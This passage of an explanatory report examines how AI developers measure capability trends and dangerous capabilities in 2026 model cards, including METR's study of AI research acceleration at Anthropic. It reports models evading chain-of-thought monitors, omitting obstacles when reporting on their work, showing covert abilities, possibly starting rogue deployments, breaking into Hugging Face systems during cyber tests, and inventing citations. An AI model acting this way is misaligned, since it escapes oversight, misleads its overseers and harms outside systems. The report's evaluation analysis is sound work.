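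For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the point where the trend bends. A simple example shows how much this choice can change the ratio. Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals, and they score 100, 102, 104, 106 and 114. If the bend is at the fourth model, the slope rises from 2 points per release to 8, a ratio of 4. If the bend is at the third, the later slope averages 5 and the ratio is 2.5. If it is at the second, the later slope averages 4 and the ratio is 2.

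A card that gives the ratio for each breakpoint helps readers distinguish one big step from a lasting change of pace. In the example, a single leap at the end produces the highest ratio when the bend is just before it. If the scores had instead been 100, 102, 104, 109 and 114, the pace would have changed at the third model and stayed changed. The ratio would then peak at 2.5 for a bend at that model and fall to about 1.7 for a bend at the fourth. With so few models, though, the distinction is tentative until the next release.

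The score for Mythos Preview had large error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, leaving Anthropic with few results at its level. Anthropic estimated the error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. The random subsets only partly capture this uncertainty, because they all come from the same original selection.

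Anthropic also rebuilt the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The model card explains the purpose of this useful check but unfortunately gives no figures for the outcome. Frequent false alarms in the past would weaken the result for Mythos Preview.

The company concluded that its capability trend had steepened and that human research was the cause, but it did not know whether the steeper trend would last. A slope ratio can't show whether AI speeds up AI research, which is a separate question.

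Some later models added nothing to this trend. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Leaving such models out is reasonable when the aim is to track the company's most capable model, but several releases can then pass without new evidence about the slope.

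For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic came to favour a lasting change of slope. Mowshowitz quotes a point estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was 2 or higher in 32 of 100 recalculations. If the card had given only the 1.88, readers would not have known there was a substantial chance that the rate of progress had at least doubled.

Mowshowitz also gives a rule of thumb that five AECI points roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task, which would make Mythos 5.2 almost twice as likely to succeed as Mythos 5.1. The rule can't hold everywhere, since a model that already succeeds 80 per cent of the time can't double its success rate. Under Epoch AI's formula, five points multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Anthropic's scale is different, but the benefit of a point on it also depends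 on the task.

### OpenAI's index and the problem of catching up

OpenAI also uses a version of the index, called the OECI, in the GPT-6.2 card it published on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz found too few data points in it to judge the trend. Mowshowitz also notes that the index puts GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol very close together, although several other tests show substantial differences.

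One of those differences matters for safety. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, even though the two models had nearly the same general score. If OpenAI had used the index as its main warning sign, it could easily have treated them alike.

Indexes of this kind also leave out efficiency. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a new model matches its predecessor's best score at half the cost, its index score doesn't change, but more people can afford to use it at that level.

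A company's own trend can also mislead when the company is catching up with a competitor. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's public index, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now about level. Some of Anthropic's steeper slope could therefore come from catching up. If the industry's frontier keeps rising by 15 points a year and a company closes a 5-point gap over one year, its own score rises by 20 that year, even though the frontier has not accelerated.

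The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer checking whether its old safety argument still holds should compare the new model with its own last assessed version. To judge whether a release gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, it is better to compare the model with the industry's frontier. If the two comparisons give different results, the model card should report both.

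### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and a larger share of shorter ones. The model may need far less time than the person, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work for two hours without supervision.

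To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve like the one behind the ECI, but with task length in place of difficulty, and finds the length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. GPT-4, which came out about two and a half years earlier, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

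Because horizons have grown by repeated doubling, the trend calculation needs a logarithm:

lead in time = doubling time × log₂(observed horizon / expected horizon)

If the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, a model with twice the expected horizon is four months ahead of the trend. Small measurement errors have little effect on the estimated lead, since overestimating the horizon by 25 per cent adds about 1.3 months.

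Errors are much larger at the top of the range. If a model completes nearly every task, the data contain few failures, and the curve may not cross 50 per cent until well beyond the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

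GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates of its time horizon, none of which it considered robust: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. It would be a mistake to quote any one of the three as the model's time horizon.

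New long tasks would fix this in principle, but they are expensive because someone has to write tasks that take weeks to complete and pay skilled people to do them. In the meantime, evaluators have less precise evidence. Mowshowitz quotes METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, which calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR also passed on Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. These findings suggest a large improvement but don't give developers a number to put into the trend formula.

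Even a precise horizon is an incomplete measure of capability. The model fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, which may not matter to a hacker who can try again. The result also depends on the token budget, as AISI's 80 per cent horizon does. A horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of a model's ability to do laboratory work.

### A jump in one dangerous skill

A smooth trend in general ability can hide a sudden gain in the skill a developer is worried about. If a model gains 60 percentage points on one of 41 benchmarks and nothing on the others, its simple average rises by only about 1.5 points. The ECI isn't a simple average, but it has a similar weakness. Its formula allows for noise in every benchmark, so it can treat one surprisingly high score largely as noise.

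Combining only the benchmarks for one subject reduces this problem. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. It also gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to examine the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, so a cyber index made mostly of exploit tests could miss a jump in a model's ability to find flaws.

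For dangers with only one or two good benchmarks, a developer can use the general index to predict the model's score and see how far the model exceeds it. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark. For example, if a virology test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a new model with an ECI of 155 would be expected to score about 38 per cent. If the model scores 70 per cent, it is 32 percentage points above the prediction, and the developer should investigate even if the model is exactly on trend overall.

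The developer would first have to check for ordinary explanations, such as contamination, which would make the score misleading, or extra training in that subject, which would make the jump real. The comparison also needs an unsaturated test. If the expected score is already 95 per cent, a perfect result is only 5 points higher, so a large gain in ability would look small.

A test for sudden change may also miss gradual growth towards a threshold. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting acceleration assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous. Developers therefore have to measure dangerous skills directly, even when every measure of general capability is on trend.

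## The dangerous-capability tests expected before release

Release decisions depend on tests of dangerous skills. Before they release a frontier model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test whether it can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it can speed up AI research. They also look for signs that a model could escape human control, though they judge the results differently. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

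The table shortens each company's wording. OpenAI's comes from the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | High; Critical | CB-2, its second threshold | Uplift level 1, with a lower "tracked" level |
| **Cyber** | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Tier 2: runs whole operations alone, develops new attack methods and adapts to keep its access | Uplift level 1: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
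| **AI research** | High: helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: fully automates AI research | Progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, or full automation | Acceleration: AI progress well above historical rates through use of the model. Automation: does the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
| **Manipulation** | None | None | Level 1 (exploratory): substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
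| **Loss of control** | No separate threshold; alignment tests and monitoring | No ability threshold; an argument about overall risk, currently rated "low" | Tracked level: enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out serious loss of control |

Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the cyber threshold even if a competitor already sells an equally capable one. Google considers the competing model later, when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

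The companies' ratings are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, while Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2, but this difference doesn't establish that Astra is better at hacking.

### Cyberattacks

In cyber tests, models attempt hacking exercises that range from exploiting one known flaw to taking over a simulated network. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models reached the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro still could not give attackers enough help to reach the critical threshold.

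Under Google's current framework, the response to an alert may include changing the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical threshold. This is reasonable when the original alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company dismiss an alert that a model has just triggered. The model card should therefore give the old and new alert thresholds and the reason for the change.

OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical, its highest cyber rating. Mowshowitz reports that, among outside testers, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra on the frontier for cyber ability, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both can be right, because a model can match the best available without beating its predecessor. Mowshowitz reads the evidence as a moderate gain and notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical, so even a very large further jump would leave the rating unchanged.

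Mythos 5.2 nearly reached the maximum score on ExploitBench and improved on ExploitGym. Anthropic still judged it below Tier 2, which requires fully autonomous operations as well as skill at exploiting flaws. The distinction is sensible, but Mowshowitz objects, as he did to the biological threshold, that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed the decision.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model card should therefore state how the developer contained the test agents and which real systems they could reach.

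### Manipulation

Google DeepMind tests whether people change their beliefs more after interacting with the model than in a comparison without AI, and reports the result as an odds ratio. The highest ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 per cent of people change their minds without AI, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 raises them to 0.9, or about 47 per cent of people. If the starting figure were 2 per cent, the same ratio would raise it to only about 7 per cent. Readers therefore need the starting figure to know how large the effect was, but Google DeepMind's card omits both that figure and the number of participants.

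Reporting the highest ratio is cautious, but the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. Two models with the same highest ratio may also differ in how persuasive they usually are.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the alert threshold, but did not say what ratio would have triggered it. To reach the critical threshold, a model must systematically change what people do in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably lead to severe harm. A change of belief is not enough, since a person might tell a researcher that a chatbot had changed their view of an investment and still leave their money where it was.

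Google calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It also recommends relatively modest protection for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, because manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other dangers and society has ways to defend itself. Google has kept working on the tests, and its October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* gave manipulation about 15 pages, including a section on testing by outsiders.

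OpenAI also used to rate persuasion, which was one of the four risks in its deep research card of February 2025. It dropped persuasion from its framework two months later, preferring to handle it through rules on the use of its models.

### Loss of control

The fear is that a model will act against its developer's wishes without people noticing or being able to stop it. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. It was stronger on situational awareness but inconsistent across the challenges, so Google DeepMind placed it below the alert threshold. Google introduced its current tracked level two months later, so this result doesn't show whether the model would reach that level.

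In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities than earlier models, but kept its overall risk rating at low.

In the first half of 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people begin to look for it.

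### Why no fixed test settles AI research

A model that speeds up AI research can bring every other capability threshold closer and leave less time to build safeguards, even though it does no direct harm. In its GPT-6.2 card, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also warns that a misaligned model could alter test results, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about their experiments. Its contributions might look ordinary but still weaken the safety measures of later models.

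OpenAI used five tests to rate GPT-6.2 Astra on AI self-improvement:

- finding the cause of a failed OpenAI experiment from its code and logs
- writing a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget
- training models on competition data and ranking their predictions against reference solutions

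Astra became OpenAI's first external release at the High level, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it. Mowshowitz singles out a huge jump on the third test. He thinks the five tests are incomplete but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

A high score can be hard to interpret, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on RE-Bench show. The model averaged 1.27 on these AI research tasks, compared with 1.04 for its predecessor. On one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold, but did not say what the threshold was.

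That conclusion is compatible with the model beating the human reference, because the script task tests only part of research. The task has a clear goal, and anyone can check the result with a clock. Researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions, design experiments and decide whether a surprising result is real, and a model could excel at what benchmarks measure but still fail at these.

Developers can also check whether AI is speeding up their own research. In misuse tests, a developer has to allow for attackers who put more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its testers did. But Google does not expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. In October 2026, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though it found that AI was automating some components,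 with humans still involved.

This evidence covers the whole research process, which no benchmark can do, but it comes late. Google can confirm that its acceleration threshold has been met only after progress has already sped up.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic tries to reduce this delay by including what it expects as well as what it has observed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, sets out the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Under the July 2026 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration when both of these conditions hold:

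1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Both conditions are hard to check because a company needs a measure of overall capability, a fair baseline, and a way to separate the effect of AI from those of hiring, hardware and human ideas.

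Earlier evidence on automated research was limited. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation supported it.

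### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR staff had far better access in the next study, which examined acceleration inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They used scores for unreleased models, compute records and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its own capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

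METR's overall judgment was less precise than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had reported about 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Those models matter because, with only the public ones, one could still explain the trend as a single leap at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old pace.

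*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses of the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

METR says its estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low if gains on the index understate gains in practical usefulness, or if growth has sped up again recently.

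The choice of baseline also makes Anthropic's rule difficult to apply. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, but the rule's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and 19 points in the past year. The ratio is 1.9, but if the index had risen by 12 points a year over an earlier sustained period, the ratio under the rule would be only about 1.6. But AI may already have been helping by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too fast and its ratio too low.

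### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Whether that meets Anthropic's rule depends on whether AI must double the pace by itself or only be a plausible main cause of a doubling. Cotra's summary fits the second reading better.

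Most of the evidence for the 80 per cent figure is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold details from the public, but it does not rule out a second confidential review by a regulator or another research group. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

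Cotra offers a rough way to test the claim by asking how much faster researchers would have to work. AI progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods also need experiments, so faster researchers still have to wait for computers. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows as before, the calculation is

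overall acceleration = *s* × √*u* + (1 − *s*)

Here *u* is how many times faster researchers work, and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. If *s* is one half, researchers who work twice as fast make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. They would have to work nine times as fast to double it. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

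Anthropic's staff do report gains that large. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the numbers came mainly from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence.

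Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher was more than twice as productive, assuming the quality and wordiness of the code did not change. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. Participants in a separate survey about AI tools (METR, 2026) estimated that the value of their work had increased by a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

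Kwa's figure is a minimum and predates Anthropic's newest internal models, so it doesn't contradict a tenfold gain. But on Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' speed would explain only a small part of METR's 1.9. The attribution to AI is therefore correct only if Anthropic's researchers are gaining far more than twofold, or if the simple model is wrong about how much experiments slow them down. The redacted evidence may settle this, but outsiders cannot check it.

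METR's researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their result is less likely to reflect what they wanted to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the project, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's report. In the model card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold because its internal use did not double the company's overall rate of AI research progress. Mowshowitz objected that the evidence could not support that much confidence. Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, and about a third of its recalculations gave a factor of 2 or more.

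Anthropic's position has some merit. The 1.88 figure describes the whole company's progress from all causes, while the card's claim is about the effect of one model. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic.

But the timing weakens this defence. Anthropic finished training the model underlying Mythos 5.2 only in August or September, so the models that helped the company over the past year were mostly Mythos 5.2's predecessors. If weaker models contributed to a pace of about 1.9, a stronger one could easily push it to 2. According to Mowshowitz, METR found an early version of Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That early version was also better at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

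Mowshowitz thinks it is plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model to keep it below the threshold. The difference between the two versions is weak evidence for that, because late changes in training can reduce some abilities unintentionally.

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in America. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

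Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, because the card was about an existing model and the filing also covered future ones. But the rule covers expected acceleration, and a company's expectations rarely change suddenly. Mowshowitz is right that the card's conclusion was too confident. Someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position, so the company should have included its expectation there too.

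### What "cannot rule out" means

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration. An interval from 1.2 to 1.6 would rule out that the developer had reached it, and an interval from 2.2 to 2.9 would show that it had. METR's interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so the right finding is that the company cannot rule out having reached the threshold.

A developer may be unable to rule out a danger because the model is very capable, or because the tests were too easy, too few or too short. Readers need the underlying test results to tell which.

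Saturated tests have made it harder for developers to conclude that a model has not reached a capability threshold. Once a model passes the easy tests, ruling out a danger requires evidence that takes longer to gather, such as trials with people or a year of data on research progress, and developers often do not have it by release day.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a biological threshold. Google DeepMind made a similar choice with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that August. The shift to this approach is incomplete, since Google DeepMind marked every critical threshold "not reached" in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two months later, however, Google used the same standard to define its stealth and situational awareness level, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly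 undermine human control without extra safeguards.

Weak tests make release easier if a developer needs proof of danger before adding safeguards. Requiring proof of safety before the developer leaves safeguards out gives it a reason to improve the tests, because weak ones then make release harder.

A release can be safe even if the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company should set such a threshold low enough that a model crosses it before the danger is severe.

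The precaution has drawbacks. Safeguards can block legitimate researchers, and if a developer applies its highest rating to every uncertain result, the rating will no longer help it decide which models need the most attention. "Cannot rule out" is also broad enough to cover both a 3 per cent and a 60 per cent chance that the model has reached the threshold.

A developer can avoid most of this vagueness by giving its best estimate, the range around it and the action it took. For AI research, an entry in the card could read: "We estimate an acceleration of 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8). The threshold is 2, and we treated it as reached. We would not have done so if the upper limit had been below 2."

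## Measuring how well a model merges research findings

Developers can measure research synthesis on harmless subjects, where they don't have to keep the questions secret for safety reasons and experts can debate the answers in public. The best-known example is from medicine and is forty years old.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, wrote about "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn because the papers belong to fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes falls sharply in the cold, to thicker blood and clumping platelets. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets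 less likely to clump. Swanson combined these findings to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested this in a double-blind trial. They randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) quoted their conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small, but without it Swanson's idea would have remained a plausible guess.

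Researchers call this pattern the ABC model. Fish oil (A) affects blood viscosity (B), which affects Raynaud's (C). *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) distinguishes closed discovery, which starts with both A and C and looks for the link, from open discovery, which starts with only one end. Open discovery is harder because there are many candidates for the other end.

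Closed discovery can be surprisingly easy once someone has thought of the two topics to connect. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats Swanson's search for links between Raynaud's and fish oil using only article titles, after removing every record the two fields shared. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 different terms and the fish-oil titles 1,059. Only 27 terms appeared in both, including "blood viscosity" and "platelet aggregation".

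### Hiding everything after a date

Swanson's case suggests a test called a dated hold-out. The tester picks a date, lets the model see only research published by then, asks what follows from it, and compares the answer with later publications. *Hakken* (2026), for example, describes how developers used cut-offs in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 to test their system for predicting discoveries.

These tests sometimes produce impressive matches. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), a system that could see only papers from before November 2024 combined four of them into a three-component hypothesis about training language models. A paper with the same components appeared 15 months later. But one good match among many hypotheses is weak evidence, so testers need to report how often the system succeeds.

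Later publications are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's ideas. *HindSight* (2026) scores ideas against papers from the following 30 months, and acknowledges that a good idea can score zero because nobody pursued it in that time. A wrong idea can also score well if a later paper makes the same mistake.

A single score doesn't show where a model went wrong. Research synthesis has six steps, and the fish-oil case needed all of them:

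1. **Finding sources:** locating the papers on Raynaud's and on fish oil, although they appeared in different fields.
2. **Extracting results:** reading off what fish oil did to blood viscosity, in whom and by how much.
3. **Judging quality:** deciding which studies were sound enough to rely on.
4. **Reconciling conflicts:** working out why some studies disagreed.
5. **Drawing the inference:** concluding that fish oil might help.
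6. **Checking novelty:** establishing that nobody had already proposed it.

### Finding the papers

The usual test of this step is how much of an expert's bibliography a model can find. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models. The surveys cited 3,815 papers, and the best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 per cent of them. The best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25.1 per cent. The newer agents did better mainly because they listed more papers, which also made their lists less precise.

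Two good experts would not choose identical bibliographies, so 100 per cent is an unrealistic target. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, check what a report covers instead. They built trees of related knowledge from Wikipedia and turned them into 144 research tasks with 44,102 points to look for, about 300 per task. The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth:

coverage = √(breadth × depth)

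A report that scores 80 per cent for breadth and 20 per cent for depth therefore gets 40 per cent overall, below the simple average of 50. The best of 16 agents reached 57.0 per cent. The benchmark is a good test of thoroughness, but Wikipedia already contains the knowledge it covers, so a high score can't show that an agent inferred anything new.

Agents also differ in what they can search. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may score higher because it can search a better library of papers, so it provides a standard set of search tools. It also records each agent's cost. Finding papers involves several skills, and *SciExplore* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research was best at identifying papers from ambiguous descriptions, while OpenAI's product was best at filling in missing references and combining information across sources.

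### Extracting results and citing them

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from searching by asking biology questions about figures and tables and giving the model the image, the whole paper or only the question. Accuracy fell in that order. Models read figures and especially tables well when given the image, but often failed when they also had to find the right paper and the right place in it.

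Agents can miss results even in papers they have been given. In one AstaBench test, agents build a table comparing a given set of papers, and the best agents' recall was only around 43 per cent. The best tools scored about 85 per cent on the same suite for long written answers, so a developer that reported only the written answers would give a flattering picture. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

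LitQA2, an older biology test, became popular partly through PaperQA2, a tool that searches papers and answers questions from them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report on a coding model, still uses both to assess "information synthesis". The testers loaded PaperQA2 with every paper in the benchmark, and access to it raised scores dramatically. But each LitQA2 question typically depends on one paper, so the test measures how well a model finds and reads papers and gives it little need to combine their findings.

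A model can also extract a result correctly but credit it to the wrong source. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports that the model used the right formula for one problem but cited a paper that didn't contain it. When asked, the model named the correct paper but gave the wrong journal and links that didn't work.

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research. In six, it relied on works that did not exist or did not contain the results it attributed to them. He found GPT-5 Pro substantially better on the same problems. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, got accurate references from Deep Think, including a recent paper he hadn't known about. The sample is tiny, but the failures occurred in a product that had web search.

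Newer measurements cover many more citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that two deep-research agents invented 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 per cent for eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per query and invented 13.3 per cent of them, or about 15. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per query and invented 3.5 per cent, or between one and two.

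Without internet access, newer models do not always invent a smaller share of their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research mathematics. The invented share rose from 10.2 to 20.1 per cent for DeepSeek but fell from 22.2 to 14.7 per cent for the larger Qwen model. All the newer models cited more works, so the number of false references per answer rose in every case. They may cite more because training with search tools taught them to cite constantly, and they keep doing so when they have nothing to search.

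Google DeepMind (2026) has since built a mathematics agent on Deep Think. The agent uses search and browsing to prevent spurious citations, but a tester should still open a sample of the cited papers, because a working link may lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

### Judging sources and reconciling conflicts

A model that gives every page equal weight will often reach a bad conclusion, even if it extracts information from each page accurately. FutureSearch tested OpenAI's deep research product in early 2025 and found that it often relied on company blogs and low-quality search-optimised sites rather than authoritative sources.

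LABBench2 includes 150 questions on this skill. Laurent and colleagues started from 100 systematic reviews, in which medical experts decide which studies are good enough to answer a question and record why they reject the others. The model sees a rejected study and has to explain the rejection. This is harder than applying a checklist because studies have unexpected faults. But the model is told that the experts rejected the study, so it could do well without being able to spot a bad study unprompted. Mixing in studies that the experts accepted would fix this. The reviews are also public, so a model with search may find the experts' explanation.

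*DeepFact* (2026) criticises benchmarks of research agents for treating expert judgments as infallible, which penalises a model that is right when the expert is wrong. This problem grows as models approach expert level.

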